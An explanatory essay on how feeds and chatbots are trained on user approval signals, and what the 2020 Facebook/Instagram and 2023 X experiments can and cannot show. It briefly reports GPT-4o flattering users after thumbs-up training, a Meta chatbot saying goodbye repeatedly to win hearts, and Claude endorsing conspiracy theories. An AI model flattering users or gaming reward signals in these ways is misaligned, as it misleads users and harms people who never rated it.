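# Measuring the society-wide effects of training AI on user approval signals

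## How feeds and chatbots learn from user reactions

Social media companies and chatbot developers both use people's reactions to decide what their products will show next. Platforms such as Facebook and X record likes, replies and viewing time, and order each person's feed by the reactions they predict. Some chatbot developers train their models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. An approval signal is any immediate reaction that a company uses for ranking or training, such as a like, click, thumbs-up or return visit. Engagement is a broader term for measured use of a product, such as time spent or days active, and it overlaps with approval signals.

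Approval signals arrive within seconds, or at most days. The harms that critics fear, such as political hostility, dependence on a chatbot and worse judgment, would develop more slowly and might affect people who never gave a rating. Yet companies usually test a new feed or model over a short period, by comparing users who have it with users who don't.

### How a feed scores a post

Any large platform holds far more posts than one person could read. Its software first narrows the pool to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates, then gives each candidate a score for the particular viewer and sorts by score. On most platforms that score is mainly a weighted sum of the probabilities that the viewer will click, comment, share or react in some other way, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022). In symbols:

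score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

A machine-learning model estimates the probabilities from the viewer's past behavior, and the company chooses the weights. X (2026) gives the same formula in the documentation of its published code, with negative weights for unwelcome reactions such as reporting a post. Social Media Today listed the weights that X published in August 2026. The table applies five of these weights, with invented probabilities, to two posts that compete for a place in one viewer's feed.

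| Reaction | Weight | Friend's photo: probability | Friend's photo: weight × probability | Political post: probability | Political post: weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 0.200 |
| Copied link | 20 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| Report | −234 | 0.00001 | −0.002 | 0.0002 | −0.047 |
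| Score | | | 0.123 | | 0.223 |

The political post ranks higher because a reply counts ten times as much as a like, even though the viewer is two and a half times as likely to like the photo. If the chance of the viewer reporting the political post rose to one in a thousand, its score would drop to 0.036 and the photo would rank higher.

These weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, not counts of past reactions, so one report does not cancel 468 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that goes through X's code, points out that rare actions need large weights for their tiny probabilities to affect the score. X then adjusts the sum. For example, it multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow the account that posted it, which in this case would still leave the political post ahead.

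Companies want advertising revenue and returning users, but they have no good way to trace either to a single decision about which post to show, according to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). Likes and skipped videos provide feedback on every such decision, so companies train their feeds to predict these reactions as a proxy. What a feed promotes then depends heavily on how much weight each reaction gets. Facebook's 2018 formula gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like. After the company realized that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation, it cut the reshare weight to 1.5 in 2020 but kept the weight on comments high. Narayanan suspects that this change favored divisive posts, since they reliably draw comments.

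### How a chat model is trained

Developers first train a chat model to continue text from a very large body of writing, a stage called pretraining. Next, in supervised fine-tuning, they train it to imitate example answers written by people or by existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, the developer's reward signals rate them, and an update makes higher-rated answers more likely in future. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes these stages for ChatGPT. The company's reward signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its written rules for model behavior, and whether users like them. In an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. It began to withdraw the update within days because the model had started to flatter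 users.

People cannot rate every answer a model writes during training, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model built at Meta from the heart reactions that users can attach to a chatbot's messages. About one message in a thousand receives a heart. The researchers assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to one in ten, and trained the reward model to estimate the probability that an answer would receive one. They then trained three versions of a chat model, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, as scored by two other reward models. The weight on predicted hearts was zero in the baseline version, 0.1 in the "moderate" version and 0.3 in the "aggressive" one.

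A feed uses a weighted sum to pick among posts that other people have written, separately for each viewer. The scoring in chatbot training looks much like this, but training changes the model itself. The reactions of the few people who press a button therefore alter the answers everyone receives, including people who would have reacted differently.

### Signal, considered judgment and outcome

An approval signal records what a person did in the moment. The person's considered judgment is what they would say, on reflection, about whether they wanted that post or answer. A downstream outcome is a later result that nobody trained the system on, such as political attitudes or well-being, and it may affect the user or someone else. Someone who says a product "gives people what they want" could mean any of these three.

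Even in small matters, an approval signal can diverge from users' judgment of a response. Meta's users often gave a heart when ending a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. In the aggressive version, the share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who had shown no sign of leaving.

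In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the engagement ranking on Twitter (now X) with a chronological feed. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets the engagement ranking would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. Twitter's internal tests had already found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking. Participants rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher overall than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how much answers vary), but they rated the engagement-ranked political tweets 0.18 SD lower than the chronological political tweets. The engagement-ranked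 tweets also left them feeling worse about the opposing political side, by 0.17 SD.

Milli and colleagues simulated a feed ranked by considered judgment instead of engagement, selecting for each person the ten tweets that person most wanted to see. This feed had less anger and less partisan hostility, but most of the reduction came from dropping tweets by the other side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed at about the same level, and readers' feelings about either side did not differ significantly from their feelings under the engagement ranking. The simulation had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and the survey measured feelings straight after each tweet, not lasting attitudes. Still, the results suggest that people can sincerely prefer content that does nothing to improve their view of their opponents, which is a reason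 to treat users' judgment of content separately from its effects on them.

For chat models, the best evidence of this kind comes from conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to search 1.5 million conversations for ones that could lead a user toward false beliefs, value judgments that were not the user's own, or actions at odds with the user's values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline.

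In one group of about 50 instances, users sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many soon expressed regret, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". The recipients of these messages had no way to rate Claude's responses. In another group of similar size, users had adopted conspiracy theories that Claude endorsed. Some of them lost money or damaged relationships, but most said they still believed the theories and expressed no regret, so their own judgment did not reveal the harm either.

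These findings don't establish that the risky content caused the higher approval. People who come to a chatbot for validation may simply be more inclined to give a thumbs-up, and Sharma and colleagues could detect regret only when a user expressed it in the same conversation. Observational data like this can show that a signal and an outcome diverge, but researchers need an experiment to find out how a change to the model affects people.

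### Randomized comparisons

People who choose a chronological feed probably differ from people who do not, perhaps in how much they care about politics, so a simple comparison of the two groups would confuse that difference with the effect of the feed. Randomly assigning people to feeds avoids this problem because the groups then differ at the outset only by chance, and these differences shrink as the groups grow. Companies call a randomized comparison of product versions an A/B test.

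Meta's researchers ran one with their three chat models, assigning users at random and collecting at least a million prompts for each version. The baseline model received hearts on 0.1% of its answers and the aggressive model on 0.128%, a relative increase of 28%. In absolute terms the difference is 0.028 percentage points. Han and colleagues give it a 95% confidence interval of 0.019 to 0.037 points. A procedure that produces such intervals will, over many repetitions of the experiment, capture the true difference 95% of the time. The interval here is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error for two groups of N prompts with heart rates p₁ and p₂ is

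√[p₁(1 − p₁)/N + p₂(1 − p₂)/N].

Quadrupling the number of prompts, N, halves the width of the interval. For the moderate version, the interval ran from 0.0007 to 0.0187 points, which only just excludes zero. Even this interval may be too narrow, because the formula treats every prompt as independent. Meta randomized by user, and one user can send many prompts and give hearts generously throughout. The aggressive version's interval could widen far more before it included zero.

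A score on an attitude questionnaire is hard to interpret on its own, and studies use different questionnaires. Researchers therefore often divide the difference between groups by the standard deviation (SD) of the outcome, commonly that of the control group. For example, if people rate their warmth toward the opposing party from 0 to 100 and the SD is 20 points, an effect of 0.1 SD is 2 points. If the ratings follow a bell curve, that effect would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. This shift would probably be too small to notice in one person, but it might matter across a whole electorate.

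Some participants assigned to a chronological feed will switch back, and those who switch may be the keenest users. Dropping them would undo the randomization, because the people left in that group would no longer resemble the other group. An intention-to-treat estimate avoids this by comparing everyone according to their randomly assigned group, whether or not they complied, but it understates the effect of using the feed. If a feed changes an attitude by 0.10 SD among those who use it, and only 70% of the assigned group does so, the intention-to-treat estimate will be about 0.07 SD. That figure describes the effect of offering the feed, which may be what a regulator wants to know.

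### The society-wide effect

All of these methods compare people who live in the same society at the same time. Many of the worries about feeds and chat models concern a different comparison, between a society in which everyone has version A and the same society in which everyone has version B. For a population of N people, write Yᵢ(all A) for the outcome that person i would have in the first society and Yᵢ(all B) for the outcome in the second. The society-wide effect is the average of the difference:

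society-wide effect = (1/N) × Σᵢ [Yᵢ(all A) − Yᵢ(all B)]

The sum runs over the whole population, including people who never open the app. No one can observe both terms, because only one of them can happen. An A/B test offers a substitute by giving some people A and others B, then subtracting the B group's average outcome from the A group's. Both groups are measured while the people around them have a mixture of A and B. The substitute is exact, apart from chance, if the experiment samples the population fairly and each person's outcome depends only on their own version.

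Comparing individual users assumes that one user's outcome doesn't depend on which version other users get. This is reasonable for some outcomes. Whether I find an answer about tax law clear has little to do with which model my neighbor uses. For other outcomes, the assumption looks doubtful. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) note in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* that the choices of people in the treatment group still affect the control group. Narayanan goes further in his Knight First Amendment Institute essay, arguing that an experiment on users cannot measure collective harms even in theory. If a ranking algorithm undermines democracy, he argues, it does so for both groups, and there may be no difference between them to measure. The same doubt applies to the experiments that changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds around the 2020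 US election, and to any launch test of a chatbot.

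## What a null result shows: the Facebook and Instagram experiments of 2020

Around the 2020 US presidential election, Meta and a team of outside academics changed the feeds of tens of thousands of consenting Facebook and Instagram users and surveyed them about politics. They compared these users with control groups whose feeds they left alone. Most of the estimated effects on political attitudes were null results, meaning they were not statistically distinguishable from zero.

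Meta paid for the research, and its employees worked on it. The lead academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, took no pay from the company for the work, and registered their plans before they had the data. Michael Wagner, a professor who evaluated the collaboration, judged the studies rigorous but said Meta's control of the agenda had affected the academics' independence, as Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

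The surveys measured two kinds of polarization. Affective polarization is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other. Issue polarization is how closely a person's opinions on matters such as immigration follow the party line. Several of the experiments also measured political knowledge and forms of participation ranging from signing petitions to voting.

### Four changes to the feed

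In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) switched off engagement ranking for one group of users on each platform and showed them the newest posts first for three months. These users spent substantially less time on the platform and spent some of the freed time on TikTok and YouTube. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while the share of uncivil content fell by almost half, according to Iyer. The share from like-minded sources (friends, pages and groups with the user's own political leaning) fell from 53.7% to 48.1%. Neither kind of polarization changed significantly, nor did political knowledge or turnout.

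*Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) describes another experiment, which removed every reshared post from participants' Facebook feeds for three months. Of the 14.6 million users invited, 193,880 agreed to take surveys and share data on their activity. Removing reshares cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%, according to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary by the project's New York University team. The control group spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average monthly user. The group without reshares spent 64% more than the average monthly user, or about 5% less than the control group.

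Polarization did not change detectably in this experiment either, but news knowledge fell. The decrease was clear among participants and less certain for Facebook's users as a whole. Reshares evidently carried much of the news that people saw, and without them people recognized fewer recent events. This decrease helps interpret the null results because it shows that the surveys could detect an effect of changing the feed.

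Many critics blame polarization on echo chambers, where people hear mostly from their own side. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested this idea with 23,377 Facebook users in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. From September 24 to December 23, Facebook ranked posts from like-minded sources lower for half of these users, as far as it could without nearly emptying some people's feeds. Such posts made up 36.2% of what this group saw, against 53.7% in the control group, or 92 views in a typical day instead of 143. Content from the other side rose from 20.7% to 27.9% of the feed, and sources with no clear leaning filled the rest of the gap. Time on Facebook hardly changed (−0.02 SD, 95% confidence interval −0.050 to 0.004).

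After the election, the researchers measured eight political outcomes, including affective polarization and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. The eighth, for how consistently people's votes and views of the candidates matched their ideology, was 0.056 SD (range 0.001 to 0.111). Its sign was the opposite of what the echo-chamber theory predicts, and it was not significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. They could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more in either direction on all eight outcomes.

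*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that replaced political ads with other ads for six weeks before the election. It had 36,906 participants on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Without the change, the average participant saw 23 political ads a week on Facebook and about six on Instagram. Removing them may have slightly increased time on Facebook. The 95% confidence intervals rule out effects above 0.043 standard deviations on both kinds of polarization, on knowledge and on participation, and effects on turnout above about 0.7 percentage points. Campaigns had shown most of these ads to their own supporters, and nearly half of the presidential ads were requests for donations, so the ads may have had little power to persuade.

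### Leaving the platform altogether

The project also paid people to stop using the platforms temporarily. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who normally spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered 27% of participants $150 to deactivate their accounts for six weeks and the rest $25 to do so for one week, then compared the groups over the five weeks when only the first was being paid to stay off. Because some people in the six-week group logged in anyway, the researchers scaled up their estimates to represent the effect of not using the platform at all.

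This experiment measures the effect of giving up the whole product, including friends' posts, groups, ads and the time it takes up. A null result would not show that the ranking algorithm is harmless, because benefits from the rest of the product could offset harm from the ranking. A fall in polarization would not show that the ranking had caused the polarization, either.

Leaving Facebook changed affective polarization by −0.031 SD (95% interval −0.062 to 0.000), and leaving Instagram changed it by −0.030 SD (−0.064 to 0.003). On its own, the Facebook estimate is just significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.049). But the researchers tested eight main outcomes on each platform, and running more tests makes it more likely that some will pass by chance. After a correction for this, the estimate was no longer significant. This null result does not show that Facebook has no effect on how people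 feel about their political opponents.

For issue polarization, the intervals exclude effects of 0.04 SD in either direction. Overall political knowledge changed by −0.033 SD in the Facebook experiment (−0.069 to 0.003), but one part of it, knowledge of recent news, clearly fell, by 0.098 SD. That is a little under a fifth of the gap between people with and without a college degree. Political participation fell by 0.167 SD among people who left Facebook and by 0.090 SD among those who left Instagram, mostly because they posted less about politics and signed fewer petitions online. Turnout did not change significantly, and the intervals exclude effects larger than about 1.6 percentage points.

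### The smallest effect a study can find

A study can miss an effect because it has too few participants. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study would usually find, and by convention "usually" means in 80% of repetitions. Researchers normally call an estimate significant when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, about half of all estimates would fall below the threshold by chance. For 80% of estimates to exceed it, the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or about 2.8 in total, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its center.

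Take an experiment with 10,000 people in each group and an outcome measured in SD:

standard error = √(1/10,000 + 1/10,000) ≈ 0.014 SD

minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × 0.014 ≈ 0.04 SD

An effect of 0.04 SD is a shift of 0.8 points on a 100-point warmth scale with an SD of 20 points. Detecting smaller effects requires much larger samples, and an effect of 0.01 SD would take about 157,000 people per group.

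Researchers can detect smaller effects if they also ask the same questions before the experiment starts. Much of the variation between people already exists then, and adjusting for it reduces the noise. If the earlier answers account for a share R² of the variation, the standard error shrinks by a factor of √(1 − R²), so an R² of one half would lower the minimum detectable effect in this example from 0.04 to 0.028 SD. Nyhan and colleagues report a minimum detectable effect of 0.019 SD for affective polarization in their sample. With about 11,700 people per group and no adjustment, it would have been 0.037 SD, so the baseline measures must have accounted for nearly three-quarters of the variation. That is plausible, since few people change their minds about the parties within a few months.

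Readers need the confidence interval to see which effects a null result rules out, because the minimum detectable effect describes the study's design, not its result. If the experiment with 10,000 people per group produced an estimate of 0.02 SD, the 95% interval would run from about −0.008 to 0.048. The result would be null because the interval includes zero, but a true effect of 0.04 SD would also be compatible with the data.

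### No effect detected, large effects excluded, no effect

"No effect detected" means only that the confidence interval includes zero, which is almost always true of a very small study. A study rules out effects above a certain size only if its whole interval lies within that limit. No sample can show that there is no effect at all, because every interval has some width.

The reshares paper's title makes the weakest of these claims, that reshares "do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions". Guess and colleagues likewise conclude that the chronological feed did not significantly alter polarization. On their own, these statements do not limit how large the effect could be. The like-minded-sources and political-ads experiments support a stronger claim, because their papers state what size of effect the data exclude. The title of the like-minded-sources paper goes further and calls such sources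 "not polarizing", although its evidence rules out only effects of a certain size or larger.

Whether an excluded effect is large depends on the comparison. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarization in the United States has grown by an average of 0.021 SD a year since 1978. The table shows how many years of growth at that rate would equal the largest effects the experiments did not rule out.

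| Change | Effects on affective polarization that remain possible (SD) | Largest of these, in years of the US trend |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | Within ±0.1 | 4.8 |
| No political ads | Within ±0.043 | 2.0 |
| No Facebook | −0.062 to 0.000 | 3.0 |
| No Instagram | −0.064 to 0.003 | 3.0 |

The range for like-minded sources is much wider than a minimum detectable effect of 0.019 SD would suggest. This is probably partly because the researchers weighted the survey answers to represent all Facebook users, which makes estimates less precise.

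These results are strong evidence that a few weeks of a different feed, or of no feed, would not transform a person's political attitudes. They do not rule out an effect equal to two or more years of the national trend.

### From the nulls to "the algorithm does not polarize"

Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) quotes Wagner's statement that the changes to feeds "did not reduce polarization or improve political knowledge". Guess and colleagues were more careful and concluded that algorithms "may not be the root cause" of growing polarization. To get from the null results to the claim that Facebook's algorithm does not polarize, one needs at least six premises:

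1. The experiments removed whatever part of the algorithm might polarize people.
2. The control groups had the algorithm that Facebook normally runs.
3. The results exclude every effect large enough to matter.
4. The participants and the period were typical.
5. A person's feed affects only that person.
6. Removing the algorithm for a few months undoes what it did before.

Only the chronological-feed experiment switched off engagement ranking. In the experiments on reshares and like-minded sources, Facebook's algorithm still ranked the remaining posts, and the political-ads experiment concerned content that campaigns pay to show. The chronological feed also changed several things at once, showing users more political and untrustworthy content and less incivility. If these changes push attitudes in opposite directions, the total effect could be close to zero even though each change has an effect.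 The later Prosocial Ranking Challenge aimed to promote content that eases hostility, but none of these four experiments did.

The change in political content may also have been modest. Participants in the like-minded-sources experiment had about 51 fewer views of like-minded content a day, but politics made up only about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw. At that rate, they missed three or four like-minded political posts a day. Nyhan and colleagues reduced all like-minded content, not just politics, because a post about something else can signal which side its author is on. But they list the small share of politics in the feed as one possible reason for their null results.

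### The emergency changes to Facebook's feed

The sharpest dispute is over whether the control groups had Facebook's normal algorithm. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the feed around the election, which it called "break-glass" measures. Some were meant to make untrustworthy news less visible. The changes altered the control group's feed during the chronological-feed experiment, and Guess and colleagues did not report them.

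Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% after election day and stayed lower until early March 2021. The original study had found a 40.9% lower share of untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Part of that difference may have come from temporary measures that Meta later withdrew, so it may not mean that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation.

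If the emergency changes had reduced the algorithmic feed's untrustworthy share by 24% throughout the experiment, the gap without them would have been roughly 22% instead of 40.9%. The drop coincided with only the last seven of the experiment's thirteen weeks, which would make the correction smaller. However, Bagchi and colleagues note that a surge in election misinformation may have masked part of the changes' effect. The two studies also define untrustworthy content differently. The original finding is probably right in direction, but its size may not apply to Facebook's feed in ordinary times.

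The journal *Science*, which had published the original paper, printed the criticism with an editorial, *Context matters in social media*, by its editors Thorp and Vinson (2024). Thorp told the *Wall Street Journal* that the paper needed no correction but that people citing it should know of the concerns, according to an excerpt in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Meta replied that it had been open with the researchers about its actions during the study. Meta and its research partners also said that the company had no control over the paper's conclusions. This reply addresses the researchers' independence, but it doesn't settle how far the control group's feed differed from the usual one.

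Later work from the same project suggests that the emergency measures had a considerable effect. As Iyer recounts, it traced how posts spread across Facebook and found that views of the most widely shared misinformation fell almost to zero in the two weeks before the election, about when the measures began. If the measures caused that fall, they may have affected the control group even before the drop that Bagchi and colleagues measured.

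The objection applies most directly to exposure to untrustworthy news. It also limits what the null result for polarization shows, because the experiment compared the chronological feed with an algorithm that Meta had deliberately restrained. If the usual algorithm is more divisive, switching it off might have a larger effect than this experiment could measure.

The emergency changes cast less doubt on other findings. Users were still randomly assigned to feeds, so the comparison remains a fair test of a chronological feed against the one Facebook was running at the time. In the like-minded-sources experiment, the control group's share of like-minded content held steady at 53.7% during the treatment period and differed greatly from the treatment group's. The changes don't obviously explain why people whose feeds had no reshares knew less about the news. The political-ads and deactivation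 treatments ended around election day, before most of the period in which Bagchi and colleagues saw the drop.

### Small effects, unusual conditions and earlier exposure

The results do not rule out every effect large enough to matter. From the political-ads experiment, which had more than 60,000 participants, Allcott and colleagues calculate that $1,000 of additional ads for a party bought at most 30 net votes. An earlier estimate for television ads is about six votes per $1,000. Online ads could therefore be several times as effective as television ads, and the experiment would still have produced a null result.

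Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users to the deactivation experiment, and 19,857 ended up in the main analysis. The researchers weighted this sample to match Facebook users on characteristics such as race, party and education, but people who agree to give up Facebook for money may differ from other users in ways that nobody measured. The results of the like-minded-sources experiment are somewhat reassuring, since none of its 272 subgroup estimates was significant after correction.

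A presidential election may also be a poor time to look for an effect, because people get political news from many sources and most have already made up their minds. In an earlier deactivation experiment, before the 2018 midterm elections, leaving Facebook reduced issue polarization by 0.10 SD. The 2020 experiment rules out an effect half that size. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the abundance of political news in 2020 might explain the difference, though the two surveys also asked about different issues.

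The assumption that a feed affects only its owner is doubtful here for the same reason as in A/B tests generally. People with a chronological feed still had friends with an algorithmic one, and those friends chose what to post and share partly based on what the algorithm showed them. Allcott and colleagues make a similar point about deactivation. If many people left Facebook at once, news outlets might change what they cover, but an experiment that removes scattered individuals would not detect this change.

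The remaining assumption is that a few months without the algorithm would undo its earlier effects. Most participants had used Facebook for years. If the algorithm had already influenced whom they followed or what they thought of the other party, both groups would have carried that influence into the experiment. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot capture effects that built up over years, although they found no difference between newer and long-time users. For ethical reasons, they reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, and they warn that the reduction might lower polarization by less than an increase would raise it.

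Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic team, made a similar point when the first papers appeared. In UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, they said they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same, and suggested that the experiments may have been too short or may have come too long after the platforms began. The researchers behind a later experiment on X suspected that first exposure to an algorithm has a lasting effect, according to PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026). If so, turning the algorithm on for people who have not been using it could change their attitudes, even though turning it off does not change them back.

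## Effects that outlast or outrun the experiment

The 2020 experiments took the algorithm away from people who had mostly used it for years. On X, researchers could test the opposite change as well, because users could choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, and some had been using the chronological one all along.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report a seven-week experiment they ran in the summer of 2023 without X's involvement. Through the polling firm YouGov, they recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, about 3,760 had started on the algorithmic feed, X's default, and about 1,200 on the chronological one.

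The researchers measured the effect of turning the algorithm on by comparing people who began on the chronological feed and had to switch with those who began there and stayed. They measured the effect of turning it off by making the same comparison among people who began on the algorithmic feed.

Turning the algorithm on moved an index of opinions about policy and current events 0.12 SD toward conservative positions (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). The estimated effect of turning it off was 0.02 SD in the same direction and was not significant (p = 0.45). These are intention-to-treat estimates, and 85% of participants said they used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

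The algorithm changed what people thought about the news, but neither switch significantly changed an index of how they felt about the two parties, which combined partisanship with affective polarization. For turning the algorithm on, the estimate was −0.004 SD, and its p-value implies that the data rule out effects larger than about 0.04 SD.

The table gives the average answers to three of the survey's topics.

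| Outcome | Stayed on chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed on algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Policy priorities shared with Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |

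People who stayed on the chronological feed gave the least conservative answers, and the other three groups resembled one another. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithm answered much like those who had used it from the start. This pattern would appear if the algorithm had most of its effect in the first weeks and that effect then lasted. But the starting feed wasn't randomized, so part of the resemblance could be a coincidence.

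### Followed accounts stay followed

Gauthier and colleagues think the effect lasts because the algorithm changes whom people follow. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Posts by political activists were also more common in the algorithmic feed (27.3% versus 21.5%), while posts by news organizations were much rarer (11.3% versus 26.7%).

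Among people who began on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account at the end of the experiment, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. The increase was clearest for conservative activists, at 0.18 SD (0.05 to 0.32). Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on the kinds of accounts people followed. A chronological feed consists of posts from followed accounts, so users who return to it keep seeing posts from any activists they followed while using the algorithm.

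The extension recorded both feeds whichever one a participant was using, so the researchers could also check what people who had switched to the algorithm would have seen if they had gone back. The share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9.0 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5) than for people who had stayed on the chronological feed.

This evidence supports the explanation's claim that the algorithm changes whom people follow, but it is weaker support for the claim that those accounts then sustain the change in opinion. People might have followed conservative activists because their views had already shifted. The samples were also small. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end, and if they resembled the full sample, about 145 of them had begun on the chronological feed.

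More importantly, no participant had the algorithm turned on for the study and then off again. The claim that its effect persists is based on comparing two different groups of people. A direct test would be to return everyone to the chronological feed after seven weeks and survey them again some months later.

The same mechanism could explain the 2020 null results. It could also explain why quitting Facebook before the 2018 midterms reduced polarization, since people who quit lose both the ranking and the posts from the accounts they follow.

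### How firm the asymmetry is

Finding a significant effect of turning the algorithm on, but not of turning it off, isn't enough to show that the two effects differ, because the second effect may have been harder to detect. That requires a test of the difference between them.

If turning the algorithm off exactly reversed the effect of turning it on, it would move the index by −0.124 SD. The estimate was +0.017 SD, which is 0.141 SD away. The published p-values imply standard errors of about 0.043 SD for turning it on and 0.023 SD for turning it off. Because the two estimates come from different people, their errors are roughly independent, and the standard error of the gap is

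√(0.043² + 0.023²) ≈ 0.049 SD.

The gap is about 2.9 standard errors from zero, above the usual threshold of 1.96, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Its size is much less certain. With a standard error of 0.043 SD, the minimum detectable effect of turning the algorithm on is about 0.12 SD, the same as the estimate. When a study has little power to detect the true effect, its statistically significant estimates tend to be too large.

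Selection is a more serious problem, because people on the chronological feed had chosen it. They were somewhat older than the default users, more likely to have a college education (63% against 56%) and more likely to use X for hard news (73% against 68%). The researchers reweighted each group to match the other on such characteristics, and the results held. They could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, which they acknowledge might contribute to the asymmetry.

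Two explanations therefore fit the same numbers. Either the algorithm has a lasting effect on almost everyone who first encounters it, or it affects the kind of person who avoids it and has little effect on others in either direction. Experiments that switch an algorithm off would understate its influence under the first explanation, but would be about right for most users under the second. Randomly assigning a feed to new users when they join would help distinguish the two, because new users would not yet have chosen one.

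The authors had not predicted the asymmetry. One of them, Philine Widmer, told PsyPost that they had expected some effect on attitudes, but not one so clearly in a single direction. An explanation that researchers form after a surprising result needs a new experiment to confirm it.

The result may also be specific to X. About half the posts in participants' algorithmic feeds were political, a far larger share than on Facebook in 2020, although the two studies classified posts differently. X's algorithm favored conservative content, and the change in opinion seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents. An algorithm that amplified both sides might move people in opposite directions and leave the average unchanged.

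Seven weeks may also have been too short for some outcomes to change. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, a summary from one author's university, suggests that party identity may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues. If so, the null result for polarization might be due to the study's length.

### Effects that grow, fade or change sign

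An effect can change over time for several reasons. A novelty effect is a reaction to the change itself, such as trying a new button out of curiosity, and it wears off as the change becomes familiar. User learning is slower. For example, people learn from experience whether an app's notifications are worth opening and adjust their habits. An effect accumulates when each week of exposure adds to the effect of earlier weeks, and it fades when the effect of earlier exposure weakens.

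Suppose an app starts sending more notifications. The numbers here are invented. The extra notifications bring in 3% more visits for as long as the company sends them. Curiosity adds another 2 percentage points in the first week, and this bonus halves every week. Meanwhile, users learn that most notifications are not worth opening. Each week adds 0.25 points to a learned loss of visits, while 5% of the loss built up so far fades:

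loss this week = 0.95 × loss last week + 0.25

| Week | Immediate gain | Novelty | Learned loss | Total effect on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.00 | −0.25 | +4.75% |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.25 | −0.93 | +2.32% |
| 13 | 3.00 | 0.00 | −2.43 | +0.57% |
| 26 | 3.00 | 0.00 | −3.68 | −0.68% |
| 52 | 3.00 | 0.00 | −4.65 | −1.65% |

A four-week test would find an average gain of 3.3% in visits. The effect turns negative in week 18, and average visits over the full year are 0.2% lower. A larger sample would narrow the interval around 3.3%, but the test would still miss the later decline.

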